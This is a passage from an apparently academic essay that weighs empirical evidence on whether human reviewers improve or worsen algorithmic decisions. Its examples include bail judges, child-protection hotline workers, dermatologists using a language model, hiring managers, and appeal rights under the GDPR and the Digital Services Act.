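The second trial, Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025), found a benefit. It covered 4,681 children reported by phone to child protection services in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and chose about 30 percent. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The score used past records but not the new allegation, which was read aloud to the team.

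Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. A broader index of harm, based on several kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant by the usual test. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

The teams seem instead to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the corresponding children in the control group, which suggests the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. In their meeting notes, they mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where they had noted uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the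 teams from piecing together a family's history and let them give more attention to the new report.

The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so the researchers simulated that case. They assumed that the 30 percent of children with the highest scores would be investigated. If workers had investigated a child outside that group, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. For children who would have been investigated only under the algorithm, they tried a range of possible benefits. Even with these assumptions, which favored the algorithm, children did slightly better when workers made the decisions with the score available, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

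Grimon and Mills conclude that workers who see the algorithm's score would do better than the algorithm alone. Their estimates of harm to children don't support a conclusion that strong. Their evidence on who would be investigated is better, because the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without the score did.

This trial is probably the best reply to Green, since ordinary staff used their discretion well under time pressure. But the researchers randomised whether staff got help from an algorithm, and the claim that staff improved on the algorithm comes from the simulation. This algorithm was also easy to improve on. It was a regression model trained on reports from 2010 to 2014, and it could give a low score to a child with no history even if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law required the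 team to investigate. The workers' advantage came largely from information the score lacked. A current language model could also read the caller's account, so the same workers might have less to add to its prediction.

### Doctors with a language model

Medical experiments often use questions with known answers, which makes it easier to compare the person with the machine. Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians lowered the accuracy of AIs that diagnosed better than they did. A recent experiment with a language model suggests the same, although its published conclusion focuses on how much the doctors improved.

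In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

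The reported counts also make it possible to work out how the AI would have done alone.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The AI alone was right 87.5 percent of the time. The physicians did better with its help than without it, but not as well as the AI alone. If we treat them as reviewers of the AI's answers, they corrected 34 percent of its errors but rejected 10 percent of its correct answers, which raised the number of errors from 92 to 128.

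In 61 cases a physician kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, and in 17 a physician gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Reluctance to follow the AI therefore did more harm here than excessive trust, as it had among the radiologists reading knee scans.

The AI's cited sources had mixed effects. Physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. Physicians already inclined to agree with the AI may have read the sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, citations may make it harder for a reviewer to see that a machine is wrong.

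The test may have favored the AI. The questions came from public test sets that it could have encountered in training, and the physicians had no patient present who could tell them something the text left out. But the AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, which was far from the best model available in 2026. The same system running on GPT-5, itself no longer current, answered 93 percent of a larger set of such questions correctly. Physicians who corrected a third of that version's errors would still lower overall accuracy if they rejected more than about 2.5 percent of its correct answers.

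Many medical trials are designed to find out whether AI helps doctors. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), for example, describes a randomised trial that recruited physicians in January 2026 and needed 35 in each group to detect a difference of 16 percentage points in diagnostic performance. A hospital choosing software needs to know whether AI helps doctors, but a patient who asks for a human to review an AI's diagnosis needs to know whether doctors improve on the AI, which requires testing the AI alone.

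### Advice before a decision and review after it

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. This closely resembles what happens under a law that requires a human to check every case, and is much less like a right to have a decision reviewed afterwards, which few experiments test.

Reviewing only contested decisions, instead of all decisions, could turn a net increase in errors into a net decrease. Reviewers with the dermatology physicians' rates would add errors if they checked everything, because the AI was wrong in only 12.5 percent of cases. By the break-even condition, the same reviewers would remove errors if more than about 24 percent of contested decisions were wrong. As in Shavell's model of appeals, this is more likely when people know whether they have been wronged.

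People who ask for a review can also supply new evidence, whereas participants in most laboratory experiments see about the same facts as the algorithm, or fewer. The Colorado trial suggests how valuable additional information can be. But company reviewers can face pressure from their employer that laboratory participants don't. They may hesitate to overturn a decision the company has already acted on, or have quotas that leave a minute for each file.

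Green nevertheless expects review on request to do little good. He points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for it, and that a correction may come long after the harm. These are serious objections to relying on such a right. He also claims that reviewers would seldom improve the decisions, but the experiments he cites for this are a much better guide to universal checking than to review on request, because nobody in them had complained or brought new evidence.

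Researchers could run a more direct test by letting people contest real decisions, giving a randomly chosen group of those people a human review, and later establishing which decisions were wrong. In Europe, the GDPR would often prevent this, because an organisation that relies on a contract or consent could not lawfully refuse human intervention to a control group. Researchers could still vary how the review works, for instance by having some reviewers form their own view before seeing the machine's decision.

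## Records of judges, caseworkers and managers who overrule algorithms

Courts, employers and child protection agencies have let staff overrule algorithms for years. Their records cover far more decisions than the experiments do, and staff made those decisions in their ordinary jobs, with effects on real people. But a gap in these records makes it hard to tell whether the human or the algorithm was right when they disagreed.

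### Outcomes nobody can observe

A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so court records show how released defendants behaved but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if a judge had released them.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm consider the same 1,000 defendants, and each would release 800 of them. These numbers are invented. "Misconduct" here means a missed court date or a new arrest.

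| | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both would release | 700 | 90 |
| Only the judge would release | 100 | 30 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 100 | unknown |
| Neither would release | 100 | unknown |

The judge released the 800 people in the first two rows, and 120 of them, or 15 percent, committed misconduct. The algorithm would have released the people in the first and third rows, so its total would be 90 plus an unknown number from the third row. The algorithm does better than the judge if that number is below 30 and worse if it is above 30.

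If released, the 100 people in the third row might not have behaved like other released people with similar risk scores. The judge may have jailed them because of something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness. Suppose 13 in every 100 released people with similar scores committed misconduct. Applying that rate to the jailed group would make the algorithm appear much better than the judge, but perhaps 45 of the 100 would have committed misconduct. Using the lower rate assumes that the judge had no useful information beyond the score, which is what the comparison should test.

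Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the unknown number. In many courts, the judge a defendant gets depends on who is on duty, so every judge sees roughly the same mix of people. Some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient colleague gets a similar 1,000 defendants and releases all 800 whom the algorithm would release. If 104 of those 800 commit misconduct, the algorithm's choices would have led to about 104 cases among the first judge's defendants too. The unknown number is then about 14, and the algorithm does better than the first judge.

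If no judge is quite that lenient, researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, then extend the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. The estimate is more trustworthy when some judges release nearly everyone.

### Bail judges in New York and a mid-Atlantic city

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency to compare New York City judges with a model the judges had never seen. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. The model can pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, and researchers can check whether the remaining 80 behaved better than the stricter judge's 80. They can do this because all 90 were released, so it is known how each of them behaved.

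In one simulation, using the model would have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that it could do this while also reducing racial disparities. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share could be much larger.

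The New York simulation compares a judge working alone with a model working alone. Evidence about human intervention has to come from judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and can reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system based on age, criminal history and current charges, but it predicted misconduct about as well as more sophisticated models. It recommended detention for the 16 percent of defendants with the highest score for new crime. Judges rejected 54 percent of its recommendations to detain and 12 percent of its recommendations to release.

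A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply be more willing to take risks. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Any remaining difference reflects how well each identified risky defendants.

They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Because the number of releases is fixed, each additional released defendant who commits misconduct also takes the place of someone who would have behaved well but was jailed instead. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, so their overrides added roughly 20 cases of misconduct and 20 needless detentions.

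An estimated 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, but this estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41 to 97 percent. Of the people the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent would have done so. If that estimate is exact, the judges jailed people who were safer than the ones they released. But it could easily be off by a point or two, so the records do not establish that.

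The 90 percent figure is more robust. It barely changed when the researchers counted only new crimes, only violent crimes or only missed court dates, and it fell only to 87 percent when they relied less on extending the trend. The 2025 journal version also reports the 90 percent figure.

### The judges who did better

The remaining 10 percent of judges improved on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between being in this group and a judge's experience, sex, race or politics, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

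The difference seems to lie in how the judges used facts outside the score. Before each hearing, they received a report that included details the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless, and an officer's notes on matters such as mental illness or threats to a victim. The weaker judges gave too much weight to uninformative details such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the officer's warnings. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different person had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones placed more on mental health, drug use and money.

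These contrasts are only suggestive. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify good judges reliably, so the researchers put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90 percent chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm. That group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. Still, judges' performance was fairly stable. When a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted one point more misconduct than under the algorithm, the second half showed about 0.7 points more, which would be unlikely if the differences were mostly luck.

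The study also provides little evidence about the value of a hearing. The judges usually decided from the report before the defendant appeared by video link. The hearings generally took less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. Mashaw would not recognise this as a chance to explain oneself, and it gave the judges almost no opportunity to learn anything new from the defendant.

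### Sentencing in Virginia

The law in that city required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have other aims, such as matching the punishment to the offender's blame, so they can depart from a risk score without misjudging the risk.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the risk scores that Virginia courts began using in the early 2000s for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, but left the final decision to the judge. The scores affected sentences. In a 2019 version of the paper, people whose scores just qualified them for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who just missed out. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people the algorithm recommended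 for one, and Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

Part of the explanation is that judges have long been lenient with young offenders, whom they consider less to blame. Young defendants got high scores because young people reoffend more often. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. The 2019 simulations suggest that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The 2024 version concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

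Someone who cares only about preventing crime could count each of these lenient overrides as a likely error, while someone who thinks it unfair to punish a 19-year-old more because other 19-year-olds reoffend would count many of them as corrections. The records cannot settle this disagreement, which Huq also has with those who want people judged as individuals.

Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research may have overstated how badly judges predict, because bail judges are probably reluctant to jail teenagers too. This is a fair criticism of the New York simulation, which assumes that judges should want only less crime or less jailing. It applies less to the mid-Atlantic study, because Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at defendants of different ages.

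Some of the Virginia judges' discretion was harder to defend. After the state introduced the scores, racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most. According to the 2019 version, this was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

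Judges also consider their own careers. In interviews, many told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may protect them from blame. That could explain why sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average, even though the scores could only authorise longer ones.

Evidence from Kentucky fits this idea. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions under a policy that gave judges recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, and McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that decisions changed even where the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision.

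The same incentive can make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so closer public scrutiny made judges override less without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

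### Managers who overruled a job test

Employers face the problem of missing outcomes too, since they never learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a serious problem, as half of the workers who left did so within about 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), and encouraged managers to use it but did not require them to. After they introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25 percent longer.

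Managers often made exceptions, hiring someone with a lower rating while turning down someone with a higher one. On average, they made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate went with 6 percent shorter stays among the workers hired, even when comparing managers at the same location who chose from similar pools of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. At locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, more than half of the gain from introducing the test disappeared.

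Hoffman and colleagues also recovered some of the missing outcomes, because firms sometimes passed over an applicant and hired the same person in a later month. When managers had passed over green applicants for a red one, the greens they hired later stayed about 14 percent longer than the red. Yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only about 4 percent longer, a difference that could easily be chance.

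The managers may still have chosen faster workers over loyal ones, but the researchers checked output per hour at some of the firms and found no sign that exceptions raised it. A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions must have happened because green applicants turned the job down. The results were similar, though, when the analysis was limited to pools with plenty of green applicants. Firms also did not assign managers at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on bail.

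Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that managers who met the applicants usually saw something valuable the test had missed. Hoffman and colleagues caution that the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, and that personal judgement may be more valuable in jobs that require skill or teamwork. Some exceptions may also have been right, even if following the test led to better hires on average.

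### Hotline workers and a faulty score

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on the child abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the child will end up in care or be the subject of another report. After the launch, the county discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the inputs, for example by recording a zero where a family had a history. The workers had therefore unknowingly seen some wrong scores.

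In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the score on the workers' screens with the one the software should have shown. Among children with a displayed score from 11 to 15, the workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others, so they were not following the screen blindly. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, but to only 15 percent in the second. This suggests that the workers had identified families who needed help, although investigators in the same agency may have relied on some of the same records.

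The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They noticed them only at the top of the scale, where the software labelled an investigation "mandatory" and they needed a supervisor's approval to refuse one. They refused in 43 percent of the cases where the fault had produced the label, but also in 34 percent of all cases with the label, so their refusals did not single out the faulty labels very sharply. Counting every refusal of a correct label as a mistake would be too harsh, because the county never expected workers to follow the score every time, since a caller might give reassuring details or the agency might have visited the family recently. By that harsh standard, refusals would have reduced errors only if about four in ten labels were wrong.

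De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still look up the original records and see a family history that the software had dropped. They think it also helped that the workers had learned to read those records before the score existed. The lack of an explanation for the score may have helped too, since workers who saw a neat list of its inputs might have trusted the list and stopped checking the files.

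This study measures whether people notice a malfunction. Most of the faulty scores were only slightly wrong, and the researchers judged the workers against the score that working software would have produced. The workers could do well on that measure without being better than working software at predicting which children were in danger.

### Racial disparities at the same hotline

Cheng and colleagues studied the same hotline in 2022 and found that the workers reduced the racial disparities the algorithm would have created on its own. After the county told them that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, they redid the calculations and confirmed the main finding in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

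| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers who saw the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The simulated algorithm would have investigated more children of both races, which by itself could widen the gap. But the relative difference was also larger under the algorithm. Black children would have been 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16 percent under the workers.

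A smaller gap is an improvement only if the workers did not leave more Black children in danger, so accuracy matters too. In the first analysis, the algorithm alone would have been right more often than the workers, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. The new data reversed that result, putting the workers ahead by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues now say that these analyses support no clear conclusion about accuracy. They add that the algorithm predicts whether a child will enter care, which depends partly on whether the agency investigates, while the workers were trying to judge something else.

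Human discretion therefore narrowed racial gaps in Allegheny County and widened them in some Virginia courts. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that giving workers an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores.

### Oversight in name only

The judges and caseworkers in these studies often overrode algorithms, but in some other organisations the people reviewing the results almost never do. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

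At the American health insurer Cigna, software flagged claims for tests and treatments that did not match the company's list of approved uses, and doctors then signed the refusals. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, because the review took place after treatment.

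A very short review time is better evidence of a token review than a low override rate is. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case, for example, cannot have opened the patient's file.

This kind of oversight has little effect on accuracy, because clerks who change fewer than one decision in a hundred cannot change the share of wrong decisions by more than one percentage point. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges would have made fewer errors if they had let the algorithm choose whom to release. The people affected also gain nothing from an official's signature, and the name on the letter may mislead them into thinking that somebody considered their case.

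### Why the hotline workers did better

When software drops a family's history, a hotline worker who opens the file can see that something is missing. But a bail judge can't check a file to find out whether a defendant will come to court, so if the software has his record right and predicts that he probably will, the judge has no way to show that the prediction is wrong. The case for overrides in these records is strongest where the software has its facts wrong, and much weaker where it has the facts right and the future is hard to predict. In Virginia, even the best model Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

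Extra information does not ensure that people overrule an algorithm well. The mid-Atlantic judges had the officer's notes and the hiring managers could interview applicants, but most of the judges, and the managers who made the most exceptions, would have made better decisions by relying more on the algorithm. They may have had too little chance to learn from their mistakes. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a crime but never learns which jailed defendants would have behaved well, and the hiring managers rarely worked with the people they chose. If that is the reason, experience would not improve judges' decisions much, which is consistent with the finding that experienced judges did no better than new ones.

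None of the people in these studies was responding to a complaint. When someone complains that the software got a fact wrong, the reviewer's position is more like the hotline worker's than the bail judge's, provided the reviewer can see the original records and knows how to read them. Reviewers may become less likely to have that skill. The Allegheny workers had learned the job before they had the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after such a tool is in place would catch the same errors.

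## How one person's review affects everyone else

A right to human intervention belongs to the person who asks for it, but the reviewer's decision can also help or harm people who never asked. When a hotline worker in Allegheny County overruled the algorithm's score and sent an investigator to one family, that investigator had less time for other families. A review can also affect people competing for the same job, passengers of a driver whose case was reviewed, and later applicants assessed by software trained on the reviewer's decision.

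### Fixed places

Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs. If a reviewer decides that a rejected applicant should have been hired, the employer must either create another job or drop someone, presumably the person ranked hundredth. That person had no part in the dispute and may never hear of it.

A successful review now changes two outcomes, so its effect on the total error depends on both people.

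| | Displaced applicant is qualified | Displaced applicant is unqualified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer admits a qualified applicant | No change | 2 fewer errors |
| Reviewer admits an unqualified applicant | 2 more errors | No change |

If a is the share of successful appellants who are qualified, and b is the share of displaced applicants who are qualified, the average change in total error per successful review is 2(b − a). Reviews therefore lower the total error only if successful appellants are more often qualified than the applicants they displace.

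Suppose 100 rejected applicants ask for a review and 30 of them are qualified. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong rejections and reverses a tenth of the correct ones will accept 15 qualified applicants and 7 unqualified ones. If the employer can hire them all, the number of wrong decisions falls by 8. If it has only 100 jobs, 22 other people lose theirs, and if 18 of those people are qualified, the number of wrong decisions rises by 6.

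Related evidence comes from research on algorithmic recourse, which means telling rejected people what they would have to change to be accepted. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) models an organisation that accepts a fixed fraction of applicants, those with the highest scores. Rejected applicants learn the cutoff and improve their scores until they reach it. Too many people now qualify, so the organisation raises the cutoff, and some who did what it advised are still rejected. The people it accepted at first must also compete again. Since the number of places stays the same, every rejected person who gets in this way displaces someone who was already in.

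In experiments on four real and two synthetic datasets, Jabbari found that applicants were more likely to succeed if the advice allowed for the rising cutoff. Giving each applicant a personal target could raise the success rate further, but would require more effort from applicants. These results do not measure the effect of human reviews, because a reviewer changes decisions without changing anyone's score. But when the number of places is fixed, giving a place to one applicant after a review still takes it from another.

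Many automated decisions have no fixed limit on how many people can succeed. A platform can reinstate one driver without suspending another, though the other drivers will share the available trips with one more competitor. A university can sometimes admit a successful appellant as an extra student, so nobody loses a place, but the university has to pay for another one.

### Shared budgets and queues

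The US Supreme Court considered who pays for extra procedure in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the disability benefits case that Mashaw criticised. George Eldridge argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped his payments. The Court weighed his interest, and how far an earlier hearing would probably reduce mistakes, against the cost to the government, and decided that he could have his hearing afterwards. It reasoned that welfare programmes have limited funds, so the money spent on protecting people who will probably not qualify may ultimately come from people who do qualify.

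Staff time works the same way. Suppose a benefits office has ten caseworkers who each decide five claims a day, which is just enough to keep up with the 50 that arrive. If two of them move to reviewing contested decisions, the queue grows by ten claims a day. After 100 working days, 1,000 claims are waiting, and a new claimant waits 25 working days for a decision. The total error does not include this delay, because the office may eventually decide every claim correctly.

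The argument depends on the budget being fixed, but a legislature can pay for more caseworkers, and a profitable company can pay for reviews without taking anything from its other customers. Refusing reviews can also cost money, since people who are wrongly turned down may apply again, go to court or turn to another public service.

Reviews can take a lot of staff time. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to contest decisions that remove or hide their posts or suspend their accounts, and platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years. If a person had spent five minutes on each, the platforms would have needed about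 4,000 full-time reviewers for both years. A platform with too few reviewers has to spend less time on each complaint or keep users waiting.

### Passengers, patients and victims of crime

A mistaken reinstatement can harm people who have no connection to the dispute. Suppose a reviewer believes a dishonest driver, who then adds 2 euros to each of the next 1,500 fares. Together the passengers lose 3,000 euros, perhaps as much as an honest driver would lose during a month's suspension. No passenger loses enough to make a complaint worthwhile, so the company will hear much more about wrongful suspensions than about wrongful reinstatements.

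Other mistakes of this kind are more dangerous. If software flags a nurse for stealing opioids and a reviewer wrongly clears the nurse, patients are put at risk. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, judges' overrides led to extra misconduct, including new crimes with victims, though those judges were not hearing appeals.

Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using the tool under community pressure, and the people who then chose where to look found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Each time a crew dug up a sound pipe, another household had to wait longer. Dropping the tool was a political decision about a whole programme, not the exercise of an individual right, but it shows how a preference for human judgment can harm people who may not share it.

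Overrides can also protect third parties. The Allegheny hotline workers sent investigators to families whose scores were too low. This mainly benefited children, who had not asked for a review. Harm to others arises mainly because the law usually gives the right to human review only to the person the software decided against. Platforms in Europe are a partial exception, because someone who reports a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that reviews such disputes, found that platforms had wrongly deleted legitimate posts and repeatedly left up hateful ones, according to Courthouse News. Ride-hailing passengers could hardly have the same right, since the platform would have to tell them which drivers it had suspected of fraud.

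### Different results for similar people

The same software will treat two drivers with identical records identically, but human review may lead to different outcomes because a reviewer may treat them differently or only one driver may ask for a review. Suppose two honest drivers lose their accounts and both ask for a review. If different reviewers handle their cases and each has an even chance of getting it right, the chance that only one driver gets the account back is 50 percent. Reviews can lower the total error and still make outcomes less equal for similar people.

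In some cases this seems a minor drawback. If software has wrongly suspended 80 drivers and reviewers reinstate 40 of them, the other 40 are no worse off than before, and keeping all 80 suspended for the sake of consistency would be perverse. Those left out have a stronger complaint if the reviewers favoured the others for a bad reason, as judges in Virginia did when they treated white defendants with high risk scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. They also have a stronger complaint when the number of places is fixed, because one person's luck then deprives someone else of a place.

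Courts deal with this problem partly by publishing reasons and following precedent, so a person who wins an argument also wins it for others in the same position. Huq accepts that human decisions can help legal rules develop in this way, whereas a model may refine how it classifies people without anyone learning the new rule. But he thinks other institutions could develop the rules just as well. A company's appeals clerk is a poor substitute for a court, because the company usually publishes nothing and may not tell its other clerks why a driver won.

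### Reversals as training data

Organisations often retrain their software on past cases, so a reviewer's decision can affect people who apply much later. The effect depends on what the organisation records. Suppose a reviewer grants a loan that the software had refused. If the reviewer was mistaken and the bank records the decision as the right answer, the software will learn to accept similar applicants.

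If a reviewer reverses a refusal and the bank records whether the borrower repays, the bank learns how someone it would otherwise have refused behaves, even if the reversal was a mistake. Court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The bank loses money on a bad loan, but later applicants benefit from a more accurate model. The benefit is limited if people who ask for reviews differ from those who don't. For some decisions, such as whether a driver took a needless detour last month, there may be no later outcome to record, so the software can learn only from the reviewer's opinion.

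Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated how changing some people's results affects a model's decisions about others. In each of 50 rounds, they took 5 percent of the people the model would reject, changed their data just enough for the model to accept them, and retrained the model on the new data. In one invented dataset, the final model classified up to almost 25 percent of people differently from the original. On real data about credit card defaults, the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false positives and false negatives, fell by more than 10 points on average.

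The simulation assumed that everyone who followed the advice had truly become a good borrower. A bank would make a similar assumption if it recorded every successful appeal as a correct decision, and it could expect similar drift in its model. But the simulation changed the data of most people the model had rejected, whereas reviewers usually reverse a much smaller share of decisions. Altmeyer and colleagues saw shifts after only a few rounds that grew as the experiment went on. They also suggest that a lender harmed by such shifts might stop offering recourse, which would hurt later applicants who could have used it.

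Errors can rise even if nobody retrains the model. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves this for a lender whose software is already as accurate as the data allow. Suppose the lender accepts everyone who is at least 50 percent likely to repay. When it refuses an applicant who is 10 percent likely to repay, it has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the applicant follows the lender's advice on how to qualify and truly becomes 50 percent likely to repay, the lender accepts, and its chance of being wrong rises to 50 percent. If the applicant only looks more reliable, the lender still accepts, but its chance of being wrong is 90 percent.

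The proof has little bearing on poor software, where there is more room for improvement. It also covers only mistakes. In the first case the applicant has become five times as likely to repay, which is surely good for the applicant even though the decision is now harder for the lender.

Fokkema and colleagues also show that the lender has an incentive to change its standard in advance to cancel the effect of the advice. If applicants only look better without becoming better borrowers, the lender's error rate returns to where it started, despite everyone's extra effort. Banks could respond to human review in the same way. A bank that expects its appeals staff to approve weak applicants might raise the standard for every first decision, so people who never appeal would also face a stricter test.

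### Finding faults that affect many people

Software makes the same error each time the same conditions occur. If location logs fail in a certain tunnel, every trip through it may look like a detour. One driver who contests a suspension may lead an engineer to the problem, and fixing it benefits everyone who drives through the tunnel. The benefit of one such discovery could outweigh the harm of many mistaken reinstatements.

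The complaint against Uber led the company to stop the disputed practices even for drivers who never complained. But that complaint went through an association to regulators who could investigate the whole system. A clerk who reinstates one driver usually cannot do that, and may have no reason to ask who else had the same problem.

American health insurance offers a better test of whether individual appeals lead organisations to fix underlying faults. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public health coverage for older and some disabled people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. The federal health department's Office of Inspector General reported in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* that some insurers were applying conditions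 that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Such a condition can affect every patient who needs the scan.

Insurers reversed some of the wrongful denials when patients or doctors appealed. But the inspectors found the extra conditions by examining a random sample of files, and Medicare's administrators issued new guidance on their recommendation. Appeals alone do not seem to have removed the causes of wrongful denials. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers overturned more than 80 percent of appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024. If insurers had been learning from appeals, one might expect that share to fall. It could also have stayed high because people appealed only their strongest cases.

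### Review as a brake on automation

Automation lets organisations act cheaply against large numbers of people. Huq considers the argument that a right to a human decision is a useful restraint, because an organisation that has to pay for human involvement will use its power less often.

Suppose it costs a welfare agency 1 euro to send an automated repayment demand, and the agency recovers 200 euros from each recipient it had overpaid. The agency gains from sending a demand if the chance that the person owes the money is above 0.5 percent. Now suppose a quarter of recipients ask for a review that costs the agency 80 euros. The average cost of a demand rises to 21 euros, and the agency gains only if the chance is above 10.5 percent. It now has a reason not to send demands to many people who owe nothing, including people who would have paid without asking for a review.

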